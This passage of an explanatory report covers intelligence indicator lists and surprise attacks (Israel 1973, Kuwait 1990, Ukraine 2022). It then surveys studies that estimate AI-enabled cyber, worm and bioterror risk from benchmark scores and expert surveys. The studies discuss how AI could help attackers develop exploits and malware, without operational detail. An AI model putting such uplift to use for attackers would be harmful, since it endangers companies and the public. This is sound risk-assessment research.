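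Finally, the staff reviews the list on a schedule. The US Watch Committee, which drew on several intelligence agencies, did this from 1950 to 1975. A careful reviewer enters each sign in a chronology under the date it happened, so that steps the adversary took in the same week appear together even if the reports about them arrived months apart.

The table shows a short invented list for an attack across a land border.

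| Step | What collectors could see | Normal level | Mainly a sign of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move units forward | Armoured brigades leaving garrison for the border | One brigade, during the autumn exercise | Capability |
| Supply them | Fuel and ammunition for weeks of fighting | Enough for a few days' training | Capability |
| Prepare for casualties | Field hospitals with blood supplies | Hospitals without blood | Intention |
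| Fill the ranks | Officers returning early from leave or courses abroad | Leave and courses continue | Intention |
| Protect allied civilians | Families of foreign advisers flying home | Departures in school holidays only | Intention |
| Justify the war | State media reporting attacks by the other side | Occasional hostile comment | Intention |

No country takes every step on a long list, and collectors see only some of the steps it does take. The number of ticks is therefore a poor guide to how far preparations have gone. Three ticks out of six may mean that the adversary has done half of what it needs to do, or that it has done everything and collectors missed half. As with the failed instruments on Santorini, the staff has to record "not seen" separately from "looked for and absent".

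Agencies disagree about who should do this work. Warning specialists want a separate staff, because analysts who write about daily events rarely have time in a crisis to reread last month's reports. The CIA's analytical directorate held that "every analyst is a warning analyst", in guidance quoted in the introduction to Davis (2003).

### Capability and intention

Under an old military rule, commanders should plan for what the enemy can do rather than guess what it intends to do. In November 1950 the commanders of the United Nations forces in Korea broke this rule. They knew China had massed troops nearby but assumed it did not intend to use them, and a huge Chinese offensive caught them unprepared.

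A government can't mobilise against every neighbour capable of attacking, so it also has to judge intentions. Batchelder (2022), in *Combating Surprise*, tries to infer them from "dynamic" capabilities. An armoured brigade in its garrison is a static capability that becomes dynamic when it moves towards a border. American warning specialists similarly argued that a large buildup is often the best single sign of intention, because states seldom pay for one without expecting to use it.

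The absence of signs of capability is much stronger evidence against an attack than their presence is for one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack next week is 10%. Collectors would see armoured units near the border in 98% of the weeks before an attack, and in 15% of other weeks because of exercises and threats. Seeing the units raises the probability to 42%, while looking for them and finding none lowers it to about 0.3%. Finding none is strong evidence only if collectors would have seen any units that were there, which is a big assumption. Most estimates of the Chinese force in Manchuria in 1950 were probably no more than half the true figure.

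Military planners would like a warning sign that has no innocent explanation. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a meeting where US officers tried to define one. Each officer offered a definition, the others disputed it, and after more than 90 minutes the argument was still getting more heated.

### Israel in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 to recover land they had lost in 1967. Israel had plenty of warning signs beforehand. Brookings' *Enigma* describes a secret visit on 25 September, when King Hussein of Jordan flew to a guesthouse near Tel Aviv and told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian units were in position to attack. The Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* reports that on 1 and 3 October an Israeli lieutenant gave his superior documents on Egypt's war preparations. Soviet aircraft then began flying Soviet families out of Egypt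 and Syria.

On 5 October Israeli military intelligence circulated a review that listed the signs at length but concluded that Egypt was unlikely to resume the war. American analysts made the same mistake. Penney's *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* quotes an official US post-mortem that called their conclusions "simply, obviously, and starkly" wrong.

The Agranat Commission (1974), the Israeli inquiry into the failure, put much of the blame on an assumption known as "the conception". It held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse its main airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. Egypt did not yet have the aircraft, so analysts thought the Egyptian troops on the Suez Canal were on an exercise and the Syrian deployment was defensive.

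By then the first part was out of date. In late 1972 President Anwar Sadat had decided to fight a limited war without the aircraft. His troops would cross the canal and stay under the cover of their anti-aircraft missiles, which he hoped would force negotiations. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* says the agency's analysts had not explored whether Arab leaders might risk defeat for political ends. The analysts therefore in effect gave a limited war a probability of almost zero whatever the troops did, as with a hypothesis missing from Schweitzer's Middle East reports.

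Under the second part of the conception, Syria would attack only alongside Egypt. Analysts also used this only to infer that Syria would not attack, since they believed Egypt would not. But it also meant that strong signs of a Syrian attack were evidence that Egypt was about to attack, so Hussein's warning should have raised the probability of both.

Earlier false alarms had made the conception look better than it was. Egypt had held similar exercises in the two previous years, and the CIA's Middle East expert thought it was doing so again, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*. In spring 1973 Israel had put its forces on alert after reports that war was coming. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, considered war unlikely, and none came, so he entered the autumn with a good record.

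The official estimate also omitted a disagreement. Five of the six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria in military intelligence reportedly thought on 5 October that war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who read the review did not know this. They would have learned more from the six analysts' separate probabilities than from the agreed wording.

The Agranat Commission also criticized Zeira for promising the army enough notice to call up its reserves in an orderly way. Israel relied on reservists, so this promise allowed it to keep few troops on the borders. In effect, the army treated the chance of a missed warning as zero. Israel began a full call-up only on the morning of the attack, after an agent's warning during the night.

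The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* disputes the commission's account and defends the conception as an ordinary working assumption that every analyst needs. That is fair, but analysts also need indicators that a working assumption no longer holds. Israeli analysts watched for the arrival of the aircraft, but they also needed to watch for signs that Egypt had stopped waiting for them. Doran argues that Israeli leaders would have underestimated the force of the attack even if they had known it was coming. If so, a better warning would have reduced Israel's losses by less than people tend to think.

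### Kuwait in 1990

In July 1990 Iraq moved armoured divisions towards Kuwait during a dispute over oil, debts and their border. Charles Allen was the US National Intelligence Officer for Warning, a post created so that someone outside the ordinary analytical offices would argue for such warnings. On 25 July he issued a "warning of war", in which he put the chance of some kind of Iraqi military operation at better than 60%. On 1 August he issued a "warning of attack". Iraq invaded Kuwait early the next day and occupied all of it.

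Most US officials had expected Iraq to use its troops to frighten Kuwait into concessions, or at most to seize a strip of territory. Arab leaders told Washington that President Saddam Hussein was bluffing and that American threats would make matters worse. The United States held a small exercise with the United Arab Emirates, and President George H. W. Bush sent Saddam a conciliatory message.

The disagreement was mainly about intention, since everyone could see the troops. It closely resembles Zlotnick's example of a large country that may only want to intimidate a small one, where the troop movement itself has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Supplies are better evidence in such a case, because a country that is bluffing wants others to see its tanks but has less reason to pay for the ammunition and fuel that an invasion needs.

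Allen's forecast was better than those of his doubters, but one case is weak evidence of skill. If a colleague had put the chance at 20%, the invasion would favour Allen's forecast over the colleague's by only three to one. His 60% also covered any military operation, so the seizure of a single oilfield would have counted equally in its favour. To judge his method, we would need all the warnings he issued, including those that no military action followed.

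American warning doctrine holds that a warning does not exist until the policymaker knows he has received it, and that it has failed if he takes no action. Policymakers probably knew that Allen had warned them in 1990, but they did not act, so by this doctrine his warning failed. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues against sorting warnings into successes and failures at all, and Allen's warning is a good example of why such sorting is difficult.

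### Ukraine in 2022

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in spring 2021 and then announced their withdrawal. It began a second buildup that autumn. From late 2021 the United States and Britain told their allies that Russia was planning a full invasion. French and German officials doubted this, and Ukraine's leaders publicly played down the threat. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

All these governments knew about the buildup, which was visible even in commercial satellite images. The Americans and British also had secret intelligence on Russian plans. They shared their conclusions more freely than their sources, so other governments had to decide how far to trust claims they could not check. Many remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

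The assumptions also differed. General Thierry Burkhard, France's chief of defence staff, told Le Monde in March 2022 that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. Ukrainian officials argued that the Russian force was too small to occupy the country. Both points were correct, but the French and Ukrainians wrongly supposed that President Vladimir Putin saw them the same way, much as Israeli analysts had supposed that Sadat would not start a war he could not win. The Americans judged Putin's intention correctly but overrated his army, which many of them expected to take Kyiv within days.

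An example with invented numbers can separate the two kinds of disagreement. Suppose the buildup has a likelihood ratio of 4 for an invasion. A government that trusts the secret intelligence gives it a further ratio of 5, while one that half discounts it gives it a ratio of 2.

| What the government has | Starting probability 10% | Starting probability 40% |
|---|---|---|
| The buildup only | 31% | 73% |
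| The buildup and half-trusted intelligence | 47% | 84% |
| The buildup and fully trusted intelligence | 69% | 93% |

The figures vary across each row with the government's assumptions and down each column with the evidence. A sceptical government that knew only about the buildup would put the probability at 31%, while a worried one with all the intelligence would put it at 93%. Giving the sceptical government all the intelligence, in a form it could trust, would close more than half of that gap. Telling it only that its ally was "highly confident" would close less, because it could attribute that confidence to the ally's higher starting estimate.

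Public statements are also an imperfect record of what each government believed. Ukraine's leaders had good reason to avoid panic and economic damage, so they may have thought an invasion was more likely than they said.

### Hiding the signs

An adversary can guess what is on an indicator list and arrange to look normal. Egypt's 1973 plan depended on this. Two days beforehand, at least 93% of Egypt's officers did not know they were about to attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*.

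An agent's report in the Israel State Archives describes another part of the plan. Twelve Egyptian fighter pilots were training in the Soviet Union, and the commander of the air force wanted them back before the war, but Sadat refused. Egypt also left its officers on courses abroad. An Israeli analyst who checked for recalled officers, an indicator on the invented list, would therefore have found nothing unusual. Israel had used a similar trick in June 1967, when it sent several thousand soldiers on leave the weekend before its surprise attack on Egypt.

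If an adversary can easily suppress a sign, the sign's absence is almost as likely before an attack as at any other time, so the likelihood ratio for "absent" is close to 1. Signs that are hard to suppress remain informative. Egypt could fight without 12 pilots, but it had to move bridges and troops up to the canal before crossing it.

Experience with deception seems to offer little protection against it. Barton Whaley, who studied deception in past wars, found that a few simple tricks worked again and again, even when the victims were practised deceivers themselves. Among his cases of successful surprise, the victim was wrong about the place of the attack in 72%, the time in 66% and the strength in 57%. But these percentages cover only attacks that achieved surprise, so they don't measure how often deception fails.

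When a government's statements contradict its troop movements, the contradiction can itself be a warning. In mid-February 2022 Russia announced that some troops were returning to base, while Western governments said that more were arriving. But if analysts treat a buildup as a sign of attack and an apparent withdrawal as deception before one, no observation can lower their estimate of the probability of attack. They can guard against this by writing down beforehand which signs would indicate a genuine withdrawal, such as field hospitals and ammunition leaving along with the tanks.

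### Warnings that change the outcome

Unlike a volcano, an adversary can react to a warning. A government that believes a warning may reinforce its border or threaten retaliation, and if the adversary then calls off the attack, the correct warning looks like a false alarm.

The table covers 100 hypothetical troop buildups, 40 of which are preparations for an attack. Analysts warn about 30 of these 40 and about 6 of the 60 harmless buildups. The government's response stops half of the attacks it was warned about.

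| Type of buildup | Number | Attacks that happen |
|---|---|---|
| Attack planned, analysts warn | 30 | 15 |
| Attack planned, no warning | 10 | 10 |
| No attack planned, analysts warn | 6 | 0 |
| No attack planned, no warning | 54 | 0 |

Only 6 of the 36 warnings (17%) were mistaken. But no attack followed 21 of them, so the analysts would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 58%. They would also appear to have missed 10 of 25 attacks (40%), when they really missed 10 of 40 planned attacks (25%). A more effective response would make their record look even worse. If it stopped every attack they warned of, all 36 warnings would seem false, and the only attacks that happened would be the ones they missed.

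Outsiders can rarely correct the figures, because they would need to know what the adversary had planned. Sadat, for example, wrote in his memoirs that he never meant to attack in May 1973 and had raised the alarm to mislead Israel. That may be true, but a leader who had planned an attack and lost his nerve might have written the same thing.

The United States tried to use this effect in early 2022 by publishing some of its intelligence, including an alleged Russian plan to film a staged attack as a pretext for war. Press reports also named 16 February as a possible date for the invasion. Russia did not invade that day, and some people mocked the warning. The date may have been wrong, or publicity may have disrupted Russia's timetable, but it did not prevent the war.

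A response can also make war more likely. According to Ynet's *Kissinger's message*, American officials reported the day before the 1973 attack that Israel feared each side's reactions to the other's precautions could lead to a war nobody wanted. Analysts can partly deal with this by giving two conditional probabilities of war, such as 70% if the government does nothing and 30% if it sends reinforcements. Officials need both numbers, although analysts will be able to check only one against what happens.

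### How many false alarms are too many?

In October 1969, during the war in Laos, American analysts began to forecast a major North Vietnamese offensive. They repeated the forecast for eight weeks, then dropped it because officials had lost patience and begun to question it, although the analysts still believed it. They renewed it in January, and the offensive came in mid-February.

Some loss of confidence in an indicator is reasonable after false alarms. If an analyst knows only that the last n mobilisations ended peacefully, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next one leads to war. That chance is 25% after two false alarms and about 4.5% after 20. But the rule assumes that all the mobilisations are comparable, and past false alarms are weak evidence about an adversary that has since changed its plans.

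Even a 4.5% probability may justify mobilising. Sadat claimed that each of Israel's earlier mobilisations had cost about $10 million. If mobilising would prevent $1 billion of damage from a surprise attack (an invented figure), it is justified under the cost-loss rule described for Vesuvius whenever the probability of attack is above 1%. On those figures, Israel should have responded to the twenty-first alarm as well. The calculation leaves out the strain on reservists and the risk of provoking a war, but including these would have to multiply the cost several times to change the answer.

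It also shows why the wording of the Israeli review of 5 October was unhelpful. On one scale that American analysts had proposed, "improbable" meant anything from 10% to 40%. A leader could accept that war was improbable in that sense and still have good reason to mobilise.

Proctor (2024) describes warning as a mindset "focused on possibilities over probabilities". This is good advice for choosing hypotheses, and it might have led someone in 1973 to consider a limited war. But almost anything is possible, so officials who have to pay for a response also need a probability.

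### What the lists can and cannot catch

James Wirtz, an American scholar of intelligence, defends indicator lists against the charge that they fail to predict attacks. He argues that the public and policymakers have come to expect "specific event predictions", in which analysts say who will attack, where, how, when and why. Analysts rarely manage this, though US naval intelligence did before the Battle of Midway in 1942. Indicator lists are meant only to show that an opponent's forces have changed their posture in a way that makes dangerous action more likely.

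By that standard the lists did fairly well in all three cases. Israeli, American and European analysts noticed the buildups, and the failures came in interpreting them. The same thing happened before the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. American analysts judged around 1 August that Soviet forces were ready to invade. They relaxed when the two governments reached a political agreement, although the troops stayed in place, and were surprised by the invasion on the night of 20 August.

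However, Wirtz's defence works only if the new posture appears on the list. Critics object that a list records what its authors expected, so it directs attention away from anything else. Some analysts use lists to filter incoming reports, so a report that matches no item may never reach a person. Before East Germany closed the border between East and West Berlin in August 1961, American analysts had studied the available signs carefully. The signs pointed to a milder measure, restrictions on travel from the rest of East Germany into Berlin, so more diligence with the same list would only have strengthened the wrong conclusion.

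The problem is greater when the threat is new. Western services designed their lists for a Soviet attack, which would have required enormous and fairly predictable preparations. Cullen and Wegge think the method is still useful against "hybrid" threats, which are subtler and harder to recognise before they become serious, but say it can and should be developed further. Analysts can guard against this problem by keeping a separate file for anomalies that fit no item on the list. In early 1962 American analysts noticed several puzzling changes in Soviet behaviour, but nobody connected them with the missiles in Cuba until months later.

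### The missing record of quiet weeks

Hardly anyone has measured how accurate indicator lists are. Artner and colleagues interviewed US intelligence managers and analysts in 2014 and found no agency that routinely tested whether structured techniques improved its work. The few experiments they found tested techniques other than indicator lists and had mixed results. In one pair of trials, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy in the first trial but had little effect in the second. Artner and colleagues also did a small review of their own, which found that papers using structured techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes but did not establish whether those papers were more often right.

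Famous cases cannot fill the gap because they are the ones that ended in an attack. Israeli ministers were already discussing an inquiry on the second day of the 1973 war, according to the Israel State Archives' *The Demand to Investigate the Yom Kippur War*, but governments do not appoint commissions to explain why no attack came. Historians therefore know much more about the signs that preceded surprise attacks than about how often the same signs appeared in weeks that ended peacefully.

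A likelihood ratio compares how often an indicator appears before an attack with how often it appears in other periods. If 90% of surprise attacks followed a large troop movement, the ratio could be 18 or 1.5, depending on whether such movements occurred in 5% or 60% of other periods. An inquiry that examines only disasters will tend to conclude that the signs were obvious, because it doesn't check how often the same signs appeared when no disaster followed.

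Researchers could use the scheduled reviews to estimate how often a sign gave a false alarm, which no study of 1973, 1990 or 2022 can do by itself. A committee that reported every week from 1950 to 1975 would have produced about 1,300 reports. Researchers could record which signs each report contained, without knowing what followed, and then compare the peaceful weeks with those before an attack. They would have few attacks to work with, and some apparent false alarms would be signs of an attack that a warning had prevented.

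## AI harm estimates made conditional on test results

Warning staffs wrote down in advance which signs to look for, but rarely how much each sign should raise the probability of an attack. Since 2025, a few researchers have tried to produce comparable estimates for AI by asking experts how much harm to expect if a model passes a particular test, so that an estimate is ready when a model does.

The researchers ask for the probability of harm given the test score, rather than using likelihood ratios as the Guadeloupe study does. One reason is that little data yet links real harm to the use of AI, so nobody can compare test scores before attacks with scores at other times. Another is that a hacking score describes a tool that may itself make attacks easier, whereas an earthquake is evidence of magma that is already there.

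### One step of one attack

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried making expert estimates conditional on benchmark results for a single step of an imagined cyberattack. In the scenario, a criminal group sends targeted fake emails to staff at a large US company, gets into its systems, installs malware, spreads through the network, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. The full scenario has six parts, from the number of such groups to the damage each attack causes.

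The experts estimated only the chance that the group would succeed in developing and deploying the malware. They had to assume that the group had already got in and could use an AI model without being blocked by safeguards. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance of success without AI at 25%, and the organisers gave the experts that figure as a starting point.

The test was Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. Each task has a "first solve time", the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The organisers chose five tasks with first solve times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked how likely the group would be to succeed if that were the hardest task its AI model could solve.

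The elicitation followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts had 15 minutes per task. They read a description and answered alone, then saw and discussed the other answers before revising their own. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to produce agreement, and the organisers combine the final answers mathematically.

The organisers invited 20 people, of whom 11 accepted and nine took part in the two-hour online workshop. Two left after an hour, and the organisers excluded two others who had misunderstood the question. Only five people's answers cover all the tasks, three from one discussion group and two from the other. The table shows the average of the final answers.

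| Hardest task the AI can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Exploit a memory error in a network tool | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Get past a filter on Python commands | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Escape from a restricted Python program | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
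| Get past a web firewall | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

At the time, the best model tested could consistently solve tasks that took people up to about half an hour. Murray and colleagues put the group's chance of success with such a model at 30–35%. For a model that could solve the hardest tasks, they put it at 40–65%.

The third task took people three times as long as the second but did not raise the average estimate. Two experts had left by then, but even among the five who stayed, the average was slightly lower for the third task than for the second. One of the five thought the task was more tedious than creative and doubted that a model able to do it could do more useful things. The time people take to solve a task is therefore an imperfect measure of how much the task should change the estimate.

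### Two readings of the same score

On the hardest task, Group A's average multiplies the original odds of success by about 7.6, and Group B's by only about 1.8. Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve complex problems would help them a great deal. Group B argued that competition tasks are isolated puzzles, while real malware has to handle many connected problems at once. Its members also thought few criminals would know how to use a model well.

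Discussion brought people closer together within each group but not across the two. On the fourth task, the average gap between the groups grew from 18 percentage points in their first answers to 25 in their final answers. A member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard a task was and more about whether it resembled a real network. The five sets of answers are therefore closer to two independent opinions than to five, and grouping the people differently might have changed the average.

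Some of the disagreement came from details the question left open. Experts asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task reliably or only once. They also saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some said this made them feel they should raise their estimates each time. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest a possible error in the opposite direction, since people who only suppose a fact may change their estimates less than people who learn it.

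Murray and colleagues conclude that writing more competition tasks would not settle the argument between the groups. An uplift study, which compares how well people do something with and without AI, would come closer. The pilot may have been most useful for identifying this disagreement before a model reached the hardest tasks. If the organisers had asked only for an overall level of concern, they would not have known what to study next.

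### Nine models of whole attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method from one step to complete attacks. They built nine models, which range from an amateur who redirects company invoices to a state that steals secrets. Others cover ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sabotage of electricity networks. Each model calculates the average loss to expect in a year:

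expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team split the chance that an attack succeeds into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK. This widely used catalogue sorts attackers' actions into 14 "tactics", such as getting in, gaining higher privileges and moving through the network. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so experts estimate each step's probability of success assuming the previous one worked. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds, as in an event tree with a single path.

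The team first used police, government and industry data to estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. It then linked each factor to one of two tests, Cybench or BountyBench. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them.

In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the kind of statement they hope to produce. For instance, if a model scores above a certain level, they might be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. A regulator could compare such a statement with a legal limit, which it cannot do with a test score.

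### From a test score to a yearly loss

One example, from the model of ransomware attacks on small companies, is an AI system that solves 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks, the best result the team used for current systems in 2025.

The team first converts the score into the hardest task that the system can solve. BountyBench has no solve times, so the team had an AI model rank the tasks by difficulty in four ways and then combined the rankings. The 12.5% score corresponds to a task called Paddle, and a score of 55% on Cybench corresponds to the task Labyrinth Linguist. These conversions are approximate, because a system may solve a hard task and fail an easier one.

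Entering the two tasks in a Bayesian network selects the matching estimates for every factor. A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of yearly losses. The table shows one round of this calculation, using invented values and an attack with five equally difficult steps.

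| Factor | Without AI | After the test result | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Chance that each step succeeds | 50% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Chance that all five steps succeed | 3.1% | 5.0% | 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | 1.1 |
| Expected annual loss | $31 million | $80 million | 2.6 |

In this example, none of the estimates the experts would have given rises by more than a fifth, yet the expected loss more than doubles. On a logarithmic scale, about half of this increase comes from the chance of success. The team used the same kind of calculation to see which factors mattered most in its nine models, and found that no single factor drove the increase in all of them.

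Drawing all the factors from one expert at a time is sensible because an expert who thinks AI helps criminals greatly with one step will probably think the same about other steps. If each factor came from a different expert, the high and low answers would tend to cancel out, and the final range would be too narrow.

### Simulated experts

The ransomware model has ten factors and five tasks for each test, so an expert may have to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For each estimate, the expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part assessed only this model.

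For the other eight, the team used answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model it told to respond as five invented experts with different backgrounds. A human expert checked the results for implausible values. The team also ran the simulated experts on the small-company model to compare them with the human panel.

The human and simulated probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied. If three quantities were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In some cases, the human answers implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated answers did.

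Nobody knows whether the simulated or the human estimates are closer to the truth. Some of the simulated answers were inconsistent because they gave a lower risk for a system that could solve a harder task and all the easier ones than for one that could solve only the easier ones. The human panel had problems too, including one expert whose figure was a third of the estimate without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked that estimate.

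In two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, current AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable AI tools might slow down skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also identify a technical cause. For quantities, they use a distribution whose mean is:

mean = (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6

In an invented example, the damage from an attack without AI ranges from $1 million to $20 million, with a best guess of $2 million and a mean of $4.8 million. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to $2.2 million for an attack with AI but puts the maximum at only $5 million, the mean falls to $2.5 million. The calculated risk then drops by about half, even though the expert's best guess is that AI makes an attack slightly more damaging. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges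 than the original ones, so this effect probably explains part of the apparent reduction.

### What two tests can't measure

At the level of AI available in 2025, seven of the nine risk models gave a higher expected loss than without AI. The increase was largest for the amateur who uses deceptive emails, although neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests how well an AI model can deceive people. The simulated experts based their estimates on existing AI models' ability to write personalised emails and collect information about targets. They were using general knowledge about AI, and used the hacking score mainly to identify which generation of AI models they were assessing.

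Estimating email fraud from a model's hacking score works only while different skills improve together. If the next model were much better at finding software flaws but no better at writing deceptive emails, its higher score would wrongly raise the fraud estimate. A model trained to persuade people could make such fraud much easier without changing its hacking score.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a test for social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving attackers access. They also linked each factor to only one test, because using more would quickly increase the number of questions. With two tests of five levels each, an expert would have to consider 25 combinations for every factor instead of five levels.

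Each test also has a highest possible score. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% the following year. Once a model solves every task, further progress can't change the estimate, so the organisers need a harder test and new expert judgments.

The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders do not adapt. Both assumptions tend to raise the estimates and make the models harder to check. If a model predicted a tenfold rise in losses that did not happen, the experts might have overestimated AI, or safeguards and better defences might have prevented it. For now, Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and offer them mainly for other experts to criticise.

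### The computer worm study

Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), used a simpler design in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. Halstead and Righetti studied worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya, which they estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively in 2017.

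Both worms used leaked code that the US National Security Agency had developed. Halstead and Righetti call such code an "elite exploit". It uses flaws in software that runs on more than 10 million systems, gives the attacker a high level of control, and needs no action by the victim. They concluded that developing an elite exploit is much harder than the other tasks in making a worm, so their estimate depends on this one ability instead of a long chain of steps.

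They also replaced the test score with the result of an imagined study. Respondents had to suppose that, at the end of 2025, researchers had found that AI "enables 25% of moderately skilled single hackers to develop elite exploits" in three months of full-time work. By default, they also had to suppose that the models had no safeguards and were open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run them.

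GovAI ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The organisers invited 33 people and gave them a 16-page briefing that left out their own estimates. The first round, in July and August 2025, received replies from eight cybersecurity experts and 13 "superforecasters", people with good records in forecasting tournaments. In the second, in December and January, 13 superforecasters but only four experts replied. With so few experts, one unusual answer could noticeably change their median.

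The respondents estimated the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. When they supposed that the capability was widely available, their median probability roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

The typical expert, the typical superforecaster, and Halstead and Righetti themselves broadly agreed on the size of the risk, to within a factor of about ten. They disagreed much more about its causes, both within and between the groups, particularly about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers were. Halstead and Righetti describe all their figures as order-of-magnitude guides.

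### A second estimate of the same risk

The study also estimated the risk from its parts. It divided attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplied the chance that an attacker would be able to launch a worm by the chance that at least one would be willing to. If the result for each class is p, then:

chance of an attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

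Multiplying this chance by the likely damage gives the expected loss from the first attack. The new capability raised that loss by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. This calculation counts only the first worm, because an attack might lead to better security or inspire imitators. The direct estimate covers all worms in the year, so the two methods offer only a rough check on each other.

The formula can give too low a chance when a class is large. Suppose there are 100,000 moderately skilled hackers, the top of the study's rough estimate, and one in 10,000 would be willing to release a worm. On average ten would be willing, so at least one almost certainly would be. If a quarter of the class is capable, the formula gives a chance of about 25% that at least one hacker is both willing and capable. But ten willing hackers would on average include two or three capable ones, so the chance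 should be about 92%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that it might have been better to include the number of attackers as a separate factor.

### Deciding whether the condition holds

A conditional estimate is useful only if people can tell when its condition is met. A Cybench score is easy to check, although its connection to harm is doubtful. The worm study's condition is much closer to the harm, but checking it would take many hackers months.

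This problem arose soon after the survey. When respondents answered, AI models were good at finding software flaws but weak at writing code to exploit them. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model was much better at writing such code. Halstead and Righetti do not think their condition has been met, because when they wrote, Anthropic had not publicly released a version without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that an equally capable open-weight model would meet it. The median expert had expected the condition to be met in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates too late.

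An official who is unsure whether the capability is widely available can use the weighted average described earlier for a doubtful instrument. For example, if the chance of a $10 billion worm is 4% without the capability and 12% with it (invented figures that match the tripling), an official who is 50% sure that the capability is widely available would estimate the chance at 8%. The survey provides no basis for the 50%, so someone has to estimate it separately.

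The survey also covers only one level of ability. If a real study found that AI enabled 10% of hackers to write elite exploits, the official would have to guess an estimate between the two figures. The five tasks in the cybercrime pilot at least give several points on a curve.

The condition combines what a model can do with how its developer releases it. Respondents also considered a model that stays on the developer's servers behind safeguards, and one that vetted defenders can use for four months before its open release. The median respondent thought each policy would lower the risk, but opinions varied widely on how much. The tripled probability applies to a release without safeguards, so a developer needs the estimate for the kind of release it is planning.

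GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* applies a similar design to biological attacks. It supposes that, with AI, the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza rises by ten percentage points. It then converts that increase into a change in risk, using a simple model based on historical cases, expert judgment and base rates. In the companion paper on method, Murray and colleagues give an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist as an example of the harm it considers.

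The condition is concrete enough that researchers could test parts of it by comparing students with and without AI on harmless substitute tasks. But the effect of a ten-percentage-point increase depends heavily on how many students could already do the work. It would multiply the number of capable people by 11 if 1% already could, but raise it by only a quarter if 40% could.

### Ask about the steps or the total?

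A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questioned the step-by-step approach. The developers ask how likely an attacker is to carry out one technique against one target, given a model that can solve Cybench tasks up to a certain difficulty. The commenter suggested showing experts the model and everything it can do, then asking them for the median annual risk. The commenter expected this to give better estimates, especially when the experts know much more about the model than its test scores.

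Jakub Krys, who co-wrote the December 2025 report, replied that experts had told the team that narrow questions were easier to reason about. The team also found it easier to agree on them. But he admitted that it was unclear whether this advantage remained when the team combined all the answers into a total.

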